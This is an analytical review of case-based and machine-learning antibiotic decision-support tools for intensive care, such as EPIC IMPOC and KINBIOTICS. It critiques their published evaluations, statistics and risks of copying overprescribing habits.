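*Using Domain Knowledge to Improve Intelligent Decision Support in Intensive Medicine* (Veloso, Portela and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool for an intensive care unit in Porto. The software monitors the patient's oxygen and carbon dioxide levels for signs of a lung infection, then waits for the culture result. If *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* grows, the software searches past treatments that succeeded against the same organism. It ranks them by how closely the patients match on eight measures, with oxygen saturation first and sex last. The doctor sees the top five, with the length and cost of each treatment.

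The test used 275 rows of data from 42 patients. For a 65-year-old man on his seventh day in the unit, the search found 23 past treatments. The top five were meropenem, colistin twice, fluconazole and piperacillin. Fluconazole is an antifungal drug and does not act on *Pseudomonas*, yet the data list 10 successes in 50 uses. Those patients presumably improved for another reason. Meropenem came first although it had failed in 14 of its 19 recorded uses, because the ranking is based only on successes. The tool shows these success rates separately from the ranking.

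This system also gives advice too late for empirical therapy. By the time a culture has identified *Pseudomonas*, the patient has usually been on antibiotics for a day or more, and the laboratory will soon report which drugs work against the patient's strain.

### ENIAPP and EPIC IMPOC

The best-documented case-based tool for intensive care comes from Imperial College London. Its first version was ENIAPP (ENhanced Imperial Antibiotic Prescribing Policy application). A larger system, EPIC IMPOC (Enhanced, Personalized and Integrated Care for Infection Management at Point Of Care), followed. It kept the case-based method and also had separate modules for dosing, resistance trends, patient engagement and estimating probabilities.

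Typing in a patient's details is slow, and Hernandez and colleagues note that re-entering data puts doctors off decision support. EPIC IMPOC therefore fills in as much of the form as it can from three hospital databases, which hold administrative records, blood results and microbiology. The software runs on a hospital server and opens in a web browser, so doctors can use it on a tablet, phone or desktop computer.

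The screen shows the current patient at the top and the retrieved cases underneath, and the doctor can add or remove cases from a side bar. Each case has five tabs:

- a summary of the main facts, such as the organism and the infected organs
- the full description, which staff can edit
- graphs of six blood markers over time, with the normal range shaded
- laboratory tests of which drugs work against the organism
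- the antibiotic, with its dose, route and frequency, and a space for feedback

This layout lets a doctor check why the software matched two patients. The graphs show, for example, whether the retrieved patient's C-reactive protein was falling while the current patient's is rising. But the layout also gives the doctor a lot to read. The ENIAPP case description has about 26 bedside facts and blood tests, so comparing a new patient with three earlier ones could mean looking at about 100 values, not counting treatments or outcomes.

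Clinicians tried EPIC IMPOC on iPads at the bedside for a month in the intensive care unit at Hammersmith Hospital in London, supervised by infection specialists. The case base held 80 cases, and the treatments the software retrieved matched the ones the clinicians prescribed about 90% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues also report that nurses, doctors and infection specialists talked to one another more around the tablet. Staff recorded vital signs more consistently, they report, and found it very helpful to have laboratory results and patient history at the bedside.

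Hernández and colleagues had earlier reported a six-week pilot of ENIAPP, run by infection specialists with about 80 cases, in which the tool "recommended the correct treatment 95% of the times". The two reports may describe overlapping work, but they differ in the duration of use, who used the tool and the result. "Correct" in the earlier report sounds like the treatment suited the patient, while a match in the other report means only that the software and the clinician agreed.

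### What a 90% match shows

Hernandez and colleagues interpret the match as evidence that the software can mimic prescribing in intensive care, but a match doesn't show that the choice was right. The clinician and the software would also match if both chose meropenem for a patient with no bacterial infection, or a drug that doesn't work against the organism. To show a benefit, a study would need to find that patients recovered more often, or that they recovered as often with fewer or narrower-spectrum drugs.

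A high match rate is also easy to reach where doctors prescribe alike. In a unit that gives piperacillin-tazobactam to eight patients in ten, a program that always suggests it will match 80% of the time, whatever the patient's condition. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they say the match is especially visible in intensive care, where broad-spectrum drugs are common. They do not compare their result with a simple rule of this kind. They also do not report how many patients the trial covered, or what counted as a match when the software retrieved several cases with different treatments.

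The trial's design may also have raised the figure. The clinicians were using the tool when they prescribed, so some of their choices may have matched its recommendations because they followed them. Infection specialists supervised the clinicians, which probably made their choices more uniform, and a trainee alone at night might have agreed with the software less often. A later evaluation of Imperial's method in 224 patients used a stricter standard, whether the drug covered the known or most likely organism.

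### What the users thought

Ten people completed the System Usability Scale, a survey in which people rate their agreement with ten statements, half favourable and half critical. They were four nurses, three clinicians, two infection specialists and one other member of staff, and none had received training in the system. Agreeing with the favourable statements and disagreeing with the critical ones raises the score, which is out of 100.

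EPIC IMPOC scored 68.5 on a scale where poor systems score below 50 and great ones above 80. Hernandez and colleagues call this score good in one place and about average in another. They suspect the true figure is slightly lower, because some of the standard wording may have confused people.

Two of the published average ratings, 0.2 and 0.8, are also impossible on the stated scale of 1 to 5. The ratings may have run from 0 to 4, which would still give a total of 68.5. The average of 2.0 for "I thought the system was easy to use" would then be neutral, whereas on a scale of 1 to 5 it is mild disagreement. With only ten people, the average is imprecise on either scale.

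The written comments were more useful than the score. Clinicians found the interface intuitive and thought it helped them follow patients over the long term. But they said it could take too much time and did not entirely fit the way they prescribe. Experienced clinicians and infection specialists worried about what junior doctors would do with so much data, and wanted the tool to give them specific guidance instead.

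The last complaint matters because junior doctors often prescribe at night, when they have the least help. A consultant can look at three similar patients and quickly see which differences matter, but a trainee may have to work through all the values and still not know whether a difference in bilirubin should change the choice of drug.

### Why the developers turned to stepwise guidance

Hernandez and colleagues concluded that a tool that mimics doctors would not change how doctors prescribe. The team considered filling the case base with ideal, guideline-based cases but rejected this as unrealistic. They turned instead to a study of how doctors make decisions about infection.

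The study described prescribing as a series of probability estimates, each adding information to the last. Doctors estimate the risk of infection, try to find its source, judge its severity, decide whether to start treatment, and later review the treatment. When deciding whether to start, they most often mentioned their hospital's own microbiology guidance.

Software could support each of these steps separately. For the man on the ventilator with a new fever, it might first estimate how likely an infection is, then how likely the source is to be his lungs or a line in a vein. A doctor who disagreed with one estimate could challenge it without rejecting everything else. Case retrieval covers fewer of these steps because it goes straight to the treatments similar patients received. If the case base contains only treated infections, it has no example in which the best decision was to give no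 antibiotics.

Hernandez and colleagues expected stepwise guidance to change prescribing more than case review would, because it would give junior doctors the specific advice they lacked, save the time spent reading past cases, and follow the order in which doctors already work. They proposed a combined system that would first estimate the risk and source of infection from blood results.

These are sensible reasons, but the Hammersmith trial did not compare the two methods, so the conclusion is a prediction. Also, the study of doctors' decisions covered UK hospital physicians in general, and intensive care doctors may work differently. The VAPrapid2 trial also raises some doubt, because its test gave intensive care doctors the kind of estimate a stepwise tool would produce, and they seldom acted on it. Better estimates may not change much if doctors are more afraid of missing an infection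 than unsure about its probability.

EPIC IMPOC later moved beyond intensive care to other wards. A copy of a trial registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Enhanced, Personalized and Integrated Care for Infection Management at the Point-Of-Care (EPICIMPOC)*, lists an observational study of the system as completed. Imperial College London says the system uses existing hospital data to give clinicians recommendations on managing infections.

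### KINBIOTICS

More recent work has mostly used trained predictors instead of case-based reasoning. For example, KINBIOTICS, which the German health ministry funded from 2020 to 2024, was designed to recommend a first antibiotic for patients with sepsis. Its pilot version used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)* (2025), by Düvel, Lampe and colleagues, describes showing this version to intensive care doctors.

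*Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* (Schmiegel, Marchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project built its models. The team had planned to use data from three hospitals but could obtain it from only one, in Bielefeld. The data covered 2,986 infections in intensive or intermediate care between 2012 and 2023. After the team removed variables with many missing values and then patients with any remaining missing values, 1,194 infections were left.

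In 550 of these, doctors had started with piperacillin-tazobactam. A single model would have tended to suggest that drug every time, so the researchers split the task. One model predicted whether the doctor had chosen piperacillin-tazobactam, and if not, a second chose among the alternatives. They tried four kinds of trained model, each using one set of measurements from around the time of diagnosis.

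They also tried a method much closer to case-based reasoning, which looked for the patients whose measurements had followed the most similar course from 24 hours before diagnosis to one hour after. It stretched or compressed the timing so that two patients could match even if one had deteriorated faster.

These are the results for piperacillin-tazobactam. Sensitivity is the share of patients on the drug whom the model identified, precision is the share of its suggestions that matched the doctor's choice, and the F1 score combines the two:

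| Method | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained predictors | 0.51–0.53 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Similar patients | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam for everyone | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Suggesting the same drug for every patient gave the best F1 score for that drug, but it can't identify patients on any other drug. The models did worse on the less common drugs. The similar-patient method identified 2% of the patients on ciprofloxacin and none of those on vancomycin.

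Retrieving similar patients did poorly here, but the test was not a fair one. The method worked from different data, with many gaps filled by carrying old measurements forward, and very few patients received each of the rarer drugs. It also had no rules for adapting a treatment.

The German models had 1,194 infections to learn from but could not reliably reproduce doctors' choices, while the Imperial tool at Hammersmith matched about 90% of them with 80 cases. The hospitals and measures differ, but the gap makes it more likely that the Hammersmith figure was due in good part to uniform prescribing, a generous definition of a match or clinicians following the tool.

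The German project also shows how hard it is to build good cases from hospital records. Doctors told the researchers that the site of infection was one of the most important facts in choosing a drug, but the records did not routinely include the suspected site. The researchers inferred it from diagnosis codes, which may reflect what doctors learned later. They also had to assume that the diagnosis came with the first antibiotic dose. The records lacked travel history and earlier antibiotic use, which help predict resistance, and had no direct measure of whether a treatment had worked. A case-based tool would need most of the same information, including the outcome.

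Schmiegel and colleagues conclude that their models describe prescribing habits instead of the best treatment and are not ready for clinical use. They recommend collecting data from several thousand patients, with the suspected site of infection and the effect of treatment recorded at the time.

### Designing for the first hour and for day three

The sources consulted describe no case-based or similar-patient antibiotic tool in routine intensive care use. The published tools have not gone beyond prototypes and short trials, though a hospital could be using one without having published anything about it. Other kinds of decision support have been used for much longer. Nachtigall (2014) evaluated a system that was not case-based in intensive care over four periods between 2006 and 2010, covering 12,965 patient-days.

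The four systems make different demands on a doctor's time:

| System | When it advises | What it needs from the doctor | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICONS | Before the organism is known | Type of patient, infected organ, contraindications | A list of suitable treatments |
| Portuguese system | After a culture identifies the organism | Nothing, once data collection is automatic | Five past treatments, with length and cost |
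| EPIC IMPOC | At any stage | Any facts missing from hospital databases | Similar patients, their treatments and outcomes |
| KINBIOTICS pilot | On admission and again when laboratory results arrive | A check against the patient's data | One recommended treatment |

Automatic data feeds save time on data entry but not on reading. Hernandez and colleagues did not report how many minutes a consultation with EPIC IMPOC took, so it is unclear whether a doctor could finish one within the first hour. The doctors who tried the KINBIOTICS pilot said the time required would most influence whether they accepted such a system, and that they would gladly use one that reached a clear recommendation faster than they could.

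For the first dose, a tool could therefore show one suggestion with the main reason for it, and display the similar cases if the doctor taps for them. It could also prepare the search as soon as a nurse records a new fever, before the doctor arrives. A short answer saves reading time but makes it easier to accept the suggestion without checking it, so the same screen would have to show allergies and other contraindications.

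Case review may fit better two or three days later, when the laboratory results are back and the doctor decides whether to narrow or stop the treatment. Clinicians who commented in the usability survey found EPIC IMPOC helpful for following patients over the long term, and the German doctors particularly valued being able to reassess a treatment. To support the decision to narrow or stop, the case base would have to include patients whose doctors narrowed or stopped their antibiotics, and record how those patients did afterwards.

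## How good are the suggestions compared with what doctors prescribed?

The Hammersmith trial counted how often Imperial's software and the doctors chose the same treatment. *A Real-world Evaluation of a Case-based Reasoning Algorithm to Support Antimicrobial Prescribing* (Rawson, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) later used a more useful measure, whether each choice would have worked against the patient's bacteria. It compared the tool's suggestions with doctors' actual prescriptions for 224 patients, who were not an intensive care sample. Of these, 145 had a confirmed *Escherichia coli* bloodstream infection and 79 were ward patients with a range of possible infections.

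The researchers called a prescription appropriate if its spectrum covered the known organism or, when the laboratory had not identified one, the most likely organism. They measured breadth with the Antimicrobial Spectrum Index and the WHO classes.

| | Tool | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 202 of 224 (90%) | 186 of 224 (83%) |
| Median spectrum index (range) | 6 (0–13) | 8 (0–12) |
| Access-class drugs | 110 of 224 (49%) | 79 of 224 (35%) |

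The tool covered the organism in 16 more patients, usually with a narrower drug. *Personalised antimicrobial management in secondary care* (Rawson, 2018), a doctoral thesis on the same project, gives an example of a two-point difference on the index, with ceftriaxone and amikacin together scoring 8 and amikacin alone scoring 6. The tool's suggestions were not narrower for every patient, since its broadest scored 13 and the doctors' broadest prescription scored 12.

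### An odds ratio that does not match the counts

Rawson and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.24 for appropriateness (95% confidence interval 0.392 to 3.936, p = 0.71). This result alone is not good evidence that the tool and the doctors differed.

The counts give a different result. The tool's suggestions were appropriate for 202 patients and inappropriate for 22, so the odds of an appropriate suggestion were 202 ÷ 22, or 9.18. The odds for the doctors' prescriptions were 186 ÷ 38, or 4.89. The odds ratio is therefore 1.88, with a confidence interval of 1.07 to 3.29 by the standard formula.

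For Access-class drugs, the same arithmetic reproduces the published result exactly. The odds are 110 ÷ 114 for the tool and 79 ÷ 145 for the doctors, which gives an odds ratio of 1.77, with an interval of 1.212 to 2.588. The two published odds ratios must therefore come from different calculations. The paper's abstract contains no mention of a statistical model that would explain the first one.

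One possible explanation is that the researchers cross-tabulated the two verdicts on each patient. The following table is a reconstruction, not published data:

| | Doctor appropriate | Doctor inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool appropriate | 169 | 32 |
| Tool inappropriate | 17 | 4 |

This table's odds ratio is (169 × 4) ÷ (32 × 17), or 1.24, and its interval and p-value also match the published ones. But the table comes from trial and error and covers 222 patients instead of 224, so the match may be a coincidence. If the table is right, the published ratio measures whether the tool and the doctors tended to succeed with the same patients, not which of them succeeded more often.

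The published totals are enough to test that second question without the reconstruction. The tool and the doctors faced the same patients, so the comparison depends only on patients for whom one missed the organism and the other did not. The tool missed it in 22 patients and the doctors in 38. If they never missed it in the same patient, the tool did better in 38 patients and the doctors in 22, and McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, gives a p-value of about 0.05. Each patient for whom both missed it lowers both numbers by one, which makes the split more lopsided and the p-value smaller. If the counts are correct, the p-value cannot be near 0.71.

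The tool therefore probably covered the organism more often in this sample, by about 7 percentage points, though the evidence could be borderline. The evidence for the Access-class result is stronger, because the paired p-value is at most about 0.03 however much the tool's choices overlapped with the doctors'.

### How an earlier version made its choices

Rawson's thesis describes a smaller evaluation of an earlier version, and the method may have changed by 2021. Rawson took 130 patients with *E. coli* bloodstream infections, put 110 in the case base and kept 20 for testing, but dropped three of the 20 because of missing data. Each stored case held the facts available when the doctor chose the first drug. The outcome took account of laboratory susceptibility tests, whether an expert later changed the treatment, and whether the patient died while receiving it.

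The software searched for the most similar past patients and gave two forms of advice. The first was the treatment that the single most similar patient had received, and the second was a score for each antibiotic based on the whole case base. An infection specialist and an antimicrobial pharmacist independently compared the suggestions and the actual prescriptions with the laboratory results, and graded each as optimal, appropriate but suboptimal, or inappropriate.

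Rawson also tried the tool on general wards at Hammersmith Hospital for four weeks in late 2017, entering 68 patients while working out of hours as a junior doctor. The software retrieved cases for only 47 of them, because the hospital had changed how its computers organised the wards. For this test, the case base held prototypes, or generalised cases, written from the hospital's antibiotic policy instead of past patients' cases.

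A conference abstract, Rawson, Hernandez and colleagues, in *Case-based reasoning for individualized antimicrobial selection*, reports another test on 130 *E. coli* cases, apparently the same ones with a different 20 held back. These are the results of all the early tests:

| Appropriate treatment | Tool | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* patients, thesis | 16 of 17 (94%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| *E. coli* patients, conference abstract | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
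| Ward patients, empirical therapy | 24 of 31 (77%) | 30 of 31 (97%) |
| Ward patients, organism already known | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

A sample of 20 is too small to settle much, as the two *E. coli* tests show. The tool beat the doctors by 29 percentage points in one test and tied with them in the other. The tool's settings may have differed between the tests, but the doctors' score also changed, from 65% to 80%, and only differences in the patients or the assessors' grading can explain that.

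On the wards, the tool did worse than the doctors. Four of its seven failures in empirical therapy were among the five patients with neutropenic sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in someone with too few of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Without these five patients, its rate of appropriate choices rises to 23 of 26 (88%). Leaving them out is a fair way to describe where the tool works, but an ineffective first drug is especially dangerous for these patients, and some end up in intensive care.

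In the 2021 evaluation, results were similar for ward patients and *E. coli* patients. Either the tool improved after the thesis, or the patients or the assessment changed.

According to the thesis, a likely reason for the early failures is that the software used only numerical attributes when it learned its weights. It gave the most weight to lactate, blood pressure and breathing rate, and little or none to the site of infection, examination findings, scans and any known microbiology. Lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen, so it helps show how ill a patient is, but it is little help in identifying the bacteria responsible.

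The suggestions seem less tailored to each patient than the method implies. In the conference abstract, lactate was the main factor, and 17 of the 20 suggestions were co-amoxiclav with or without an aminoglycoside (the family that includes gentamicin and amikacin). A simple rule of giving everyone co-amoxiclav and adding an aminoglycoside when lactate is high might have produced most of the same advice. Many intensive care patients have a high lactate, so a tool that escalates treatment on that basis could lose much of its advantage in suggesting narrower-spectrum treatment.

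### Why the suggestions were narrower

The software recommended narrower-spectrum antibiotics than doctors prescribed, although nobody had designed it to prefer them. Timothy Rawson told Healio that this result was surprising (*Algorithm offers narrower-spectrum antibiotic recommendations than those of clinical practice*, 2020). He suggested that doctors may prescribe more broadly than they need to, especially when a patient does not fit neatly into a guideline.

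That fits the interviews with intensive care doctors, who leaned towards treatment when unsure. But the design of the comparison may also have favoured the tool. In the thesis, every stored patient in the *E. coli* test had *E. coli* in the blood, which settled in advance the hardest question for the doctor, namely which organism was causing the infection. The doctor had to allow for *Staphylococcus aureus*, *Pseudomonas* and others, so a prescription that looks too broad once *E. coli* has grown may have been sensible when it was written. If the 2021 evaluation used a similar case base, the tool had this advantage in 145 of the 224 comparisons.

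On the wards, the narrower suggestions may simply have reflected the hospital policy Rawson used to write the prototypes. The thesis also compared breadth only among the 24 patients for whom the tool's suggestion was appropriate. Their average spectrum index was 4.7 with the tool's grouped advice and 7.1 with what doctors prescribed. Excluding the other patients makes sense for finding unnecessary breadth, but it hides any cases in which the suggestion was inappropriate because it was too narrow.

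*Development of antibiotic treatment algorithms based on local ecology* (2014) shows that similar coverage can come with very different amounts of broad-spectrum treatment. The study compared two sets of rules, neither of them case-based, with what doctors had prescribed in 113 episodes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in intensive care. One set relied on the bacteria common in the unit. The other used surveillance cultures, which are samples that staff routinely take from a patient's airways before anyone suspects an infection.

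| | Appropriate | Included a carbapenem |
|---|---|---|
| Rules based on the unit's bacteria | 88.5% | 81.4% |
| Rules based on the patient's earlier cultures | 87.6% | 21.2% |
| Doctors' prescriptions | 84.1% | Not compared here |

Carbapenems are a family of very broad antibiotics that includes meropenem. In the paired analysis, coverage did not differ significantly between any two of the three approaches, but the rules that used the patient's own cultures chose narrower treatment than either the doctors or the other rules. The version in the thesis largely ignored earlier cultures, but this result is a good reason for a case-based tool in intensive care to give them a large weight.

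### What a comparison on paper leaves out

The thesis and the 2021 evaluation both compared the tool's suggestions with decisions that doctors had made without them, so neither can show what doctors would do with the advice. If doctors had always followed it, the first treatment would have missed the organism in 22 patients instead of 38. Following it only when it was right would have reduced the number further, but if doctors had rejected the good suggestions and accepted the bad ones, the tool would have done harm. Rawson acknowledged this limitation to Healio, noting that team dynamics and "prescribing etiquette" strongly influence which antibiotics patients get. In 2020, the group was setting up a prospective evaluation.

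The *E. coli* patients also all had a proven infection, so the decision whether to treat them was easy in hindsight. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the tool would handle the many intensive care patients who have a fever but no bacterial infection. An unnecessary drug can count as appropriate if it covers the organism that the assessors consider most likely. *E. coli* caused only a minority of the pneumonias in the VAPrapid2 trial, so good results against it may not apply to ventilated patients.

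Coverage is also a laboratory measure, and it does not always predict whether a patient recovers. A drug can stop bacteria growing in a dish but reach the lungs at too low a concentration, or be given after the patient's organs have begun to fail. Patients can recover even when the first drug does not cover the organism, if the doctor switches drugs in time.

### Trials in which doctors received advice

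Other kinds of antibiotic decision support have been tested further than case-based tools. TREAT, which uses a causal probabilistic network, went through a randomised trial in the 2000s. Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013), in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*, report that it significantly increased the share of patients who received appropriate empirical therapy, shortened hospital stays and reduced the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics. The trial was too small to establish whether TREAT affected deaths within a month.

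The TREAT trial is the best evidence that software can make real prescriptions both more likely to cover the infecting bacteria and narrower in spectrum. It also weakens one of the Imperial group's objections to probabilistic networks, that they tend to recommend broad-spectrum drugs. But TREAT is not a case-based system, and the trial did not focus on intensive care.

Hernandez and colleagues cite a 2005 intensive care study by Sintchenko and colleagues, in which a handheld tool reduced antibiotic prescribing. The tool gave doctors local antibiotic guidelines, so the study supports bringing advice to the bedside more than any particular way of producing it.

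The wider evidence suggests that computerised support improves antibiotic prescribing, but the evidence that it helps patients is weak. Bosetti and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 45 studies of computerised support for antimicrobial stewardship, in which hospital patients were about one and a half times as likely to receive appropriate treatment with such support (relative risk 1.49, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.08). The high-quality studies gave a similar estimate of 1.53, but with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 2.44, which is compatible with no effect. The meta-analysis found little evidence of an effect on deaths or length of stay. An earlier review by Rawson's group covered 58 studies of 38 systems and found only two randomised trials, one of them in a hospital.

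Many stewardship studies compare prescribing before and after a change, with no control group. In one review that Bosetti and colleagues cite, 675 of 825 studies (82%) did so. With this design, researchers can easily credit the software with an improvement that came from a new consultant, an infection control campaign or an unusually bad starting month.

Even a well-designed trial may fail to show a benefit because doctors do not use the software. The COMPASS trial randomised groups of hospital patients and found no reduction in antibiotic exposure with a computerised stewardship system. Doctors used the system in only about one in four admissions that involved an antimicrobial prescription, and after an average delay of 8.9 days. They could skip the prescription review step, and often did. They complained that the system took extra time, but in timed tests on written cases, prescribing with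 it generally took no longer than usual.

With low uptake, a trial of the Imperial tool would need many more patients to detect a benefit. If doctors consulted it for a quarter of their patients and followed every suggestion, a gain of 7 percentage points in coverage would shrink to just under 2 points across all patients. Bosetti and colleagues cite a review of 55 studies of decision support, not limited to antibiotics, in which only 12.4% reported how often doctors used the software. Overall uptake was 34.2%.

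Newer AI systems have not yet filled this gap in the evidence. *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support* (Mustafa, Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 hospital studies published between 2016 and January 2026, none of them a randomised trial. Most of the studies used old records to build or check a model. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* (Talianu, Fraser-Krauss and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Imperial group with a different scope, includes a 2017 randomised trial in intensive care, but the software in that trial predicted severe sepsis and did not choose antibiotics. Talianu and colleagues conclude that AI decision support for infections has largely not reached clinical settings, even though some systems match clinicians' accuracy on diagnosis and prescribing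 tasks.

Researchers have started to test how such advice affects doctors, using written cases. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions* reports a 2025 randomised study by Bolton and colleagues, in which clinicians made most decisions about switching antibiotics the same way with or without the software.

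## Can learning from past prescriptions lead to too many or too broad antibiotics?

Unless someone writes rules for adapting old treatments, a case-based tool can only suggest what doctors have prescribed before, including what they prescribed out of habit or caution. This creates a risk of overprescription, but the tool that Rawson and colleagues evaluated suggested narrower drugs than doctors had chosen. The risk depends largely on what the designers count as a success and on how they add and remove cases.

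### Copied habits

Hernandez and colleagues report that 41% to 66% of antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care are inappropriate, but they don't say what counted as inappropriate. A case base built from a unit's unchecked records would contain many of these prescriptions, and searches would most often return the treatments the unit uses most. For example, if a unit gives meropenem to nearly every ventilated patient with a fever, almost every similar patient in the case base will have received it, and the software will have little else to suggest.

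The same problem affects software that advises when to switch a patient from intravenous to oral antibiotics, a change that often also narrows the treatment. *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making* (Bolton, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in US intensive care data, the mean spectrum index fell from 8.25 before the switch to 5.89 after it. The researchers trained neural networks, which were not case-based, to predict whether a patient was on intravenous or oral antibiotics on a given day. The records did not show whether a doctor had considered switching earlier, so the researchers treated what doctors did as the right answer. They warn that suggestions based on historical prescribing may be "out of date".

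*Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19% of patients in England remain on intravenous antibiotics despite meeting the criteria for switching. A model trained on doctors' decisions averages over many doctors, so it can flag a patient whose own doctor was unusually slow, but it cannot correct a delay that most doctors share. The paper therefore goes a little too far in arguing that such a model can at best reproduce these delays. The simpler of Bolton's models flagged 70% of patients as able to switch earlier than they did, or 38% with a stricter cut-off, though nobody knows how many of those earlier switches would have been safe.

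Case retrieval works similarly. A majority vote among the five most similar patients discards meropenem if only one received it and the other four received a narrow drug, but recommends meropenem if four received it, preserving the habit of prescribing it.

Testing the software against past prescriptions will not expose copied habits, because the software scores well by copying them. A talk in the November 2026 conference programme of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) makes this point about models that recommend intensive care treatment for sepsis, warning that the standard scores measure only imitation and cannot detect "toxic mimicry". A 2026 simulation, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found a related problem with testing. Researchers often sort patient records into fixed blocks of time before training a model,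 although doctors make decisions at irregular intervals. Models trained this way adapted poorly to irregular timing, and tests on records sorted the same way did not reveal the fault.

### Advice that returns as evidence

Once doctors start using a case-based tool, some of the new cases will reflect the tool's advice. Suppose the case base holds ten patients similar to the man on the ventilator, six of whom received a broad drug and four a narrow one. The tool suggests the more common choice, the broad drug. Half the doctors follow the suggestion, and the other half prescribe as before, giving the broad drug 60% of the time.

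Of the next 40 such patients, 20 receive the broad drug because the software suggested it and another 12 because their doctors would have chosen it anyway. Now 38 of the 50 patients in the case base (76%) have received the broad drug, up from 60%, although there is no new evidence on whether it works better. A doctor may interpret the increase as growing agreement among colleagues.

The same loop would reinforce narrow prescribing if most of the original patients had received the narrow drug. Recording outcomes may not break the loop, because most of the new patients will recover and their cases will look like further successes.

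One safeguard is to record whether the doctor saw the suggestion before prescribing, and to count only choices made without seeing it when totalling past prescriptions. Such cases would become scarce if everyone used the tool. Another safeguard is to give a case full weight only once laboratory results support the treatment, but the many patients whose cultures grow nothing would then never receive full weight. The Hammersmith trial lasted a month, too short to show whether such a drift occurs.

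### Old cases and changing resistance

Old cases can lead to prescriptions that are too narrow or too broad. If resistance has risen since a patient recovered on a narrow drug, the case makes that drug look more effective than it now is. If a resistant strain spread through the unit three years ago and has since disappeared, cases from that period will still support the broad drugs that patients needed then.

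Software could reduce the influence of outdated prescriptions by halving a case's weight every year, so that a three-year-old case counts for an eighth as much as a new one. However, this could also discount useful cases. In a case base of 80 patients, the only example of a rare infection may be several years old. An old case may also still accurately describe how an illness develops long after its treatment is out of date.

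It would therefore be better to keep the old case and reassess its treatment against current laboratory figures. *Implementation of a Computerized Decision Support System* (Rodriguez-Maresca, Sorlozano and colleagues, 2014) describes an intensive care tool that used such figures, though it was not case-based. The tool mapped local resistance from the hospital laboratory's own data and reported the best empirical option for the bacteria most likely responsible. The study included 218 patients with suspected hospital-acquired infections.

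### Why ranking by recovery does not solve the problem

Ranking treatments by patient outcomes, to avoid copying doctors' habits, can make broad antibiotics look worse than they are because sicker patients tend to receive them. This prescribing pattern can also lead to overprescription when the software matches patients on severity.

Doctors give very ill patients broad antibiotics partly because a mistake could kill them. A patient whose lactate is high because of blood loss may match patients who had severe infections, and the software will then suggest the drugs those patients received. The early Imperial version could make this error because it relied heavily on lactate.

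Recovery is also poor evidence that a drug worked when the patient never needed it. If the man on the ventilator has only a bruised lung, his record will still show meropenem followed by recovery, and a case base of treated infections has no untreated patients to compare him with. The Imperial group has also worked on estimating outcomes that records lack, in a paper on stopping antibiotics (Bolton, Rawson and colleagues, 2022, *Machine learning and synthetic outcome estimation for individualised antimicrobial cessation*).

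The recorded outcome leaves out resistance, because a case normally ends with one patient's recovery or death. If the man's meropenem leads to a resistant infection in the next bed, nothing in that patient's case will link the infection to the man's prescription. Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, describe this as a collective-action problem in which each doctor does what is best for their own patient, and antibiotics gradually lose their effect for the whole ward.

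### What a penalty for breadth does

An invented example shows how these omissions favour broad drugs. Of 100 treated patients, 60 have no bacterial infection. A broad drug covers the bacteria in 38 of the other 40, and a narrow drug covers them in 30. Treatment counts as a failure only if the patient has a bacterial infection that the drug does not cover, so the 60 patients without one count as successes whichever drug they receive.

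| | Broad drug | Narrow drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected patients | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Infections covered | 38 | 30 | 0 |
| Success rate | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| Units of spectrum | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Ranking drugs by success always puts the broad drug first, even if it covers only one more infection than the narrow one, because extra breadth can raise the number of successes but never lower it. Of the 98 successes on the broad drug, 60 would have happened without treatment.

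The designers can change the ranking by subtracting a penalty for each unit of spectrum:

**score = success rate − (penalty × units of spectrum)**

Switching from the broad drug to the narrow one uses 5 fewer units but lowers success by 8 percentage points. The narrow drug therefore scores higher than the broad one when 5 × penalty is more than 0.08, that is, when the penalty is above 0.016. Compared with no drug, the narrow drug raises success by 30 percentage points and uses 5 units, so it scores higher when 5 × penalty is less than 0.30, that is, when the penalty is below 0.06. Between those two penalties, the narrow drug has the highest score of the three.

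| Penalty per unit | Broad drug | Narrow drug | No drug | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Broad |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.60 | Broad |
| 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Narrow |
| 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.60 | None |

These scores assume that all 100 patients have the same 40% chance of bacterial infection. If the software can estimate the chance for each patient, a penalty need not mean narrower treatment for everyone. With a penalty of 0.03 and the same drugs, giving no drug scores highest for a patient with a 10% chance of infection, and the broad drug scores highest for one with a 90% chance. A case base that records uninfected patients simply as successes gives the software no way to tell these patients apart.

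### Present patients and future ones

Setting the penalty is an ethical choice that no laboratory measurement can settle, because it determines how much harm to accept for one group of patients to protect another. Moving all 100 patients from the broad drug to the narrow one saves 500 units of spectrum and leaves eight more infections uncovered. At a penalty of 0.016, these effects balance, with about 62 units saved offsetting each uncovered infection. The eight patients would bear the harm now, and the benefit would go to people who might otherwise catch a resistant infection later. Leaving the penalty at zero is also a choice, because it gives those future patients no weight.

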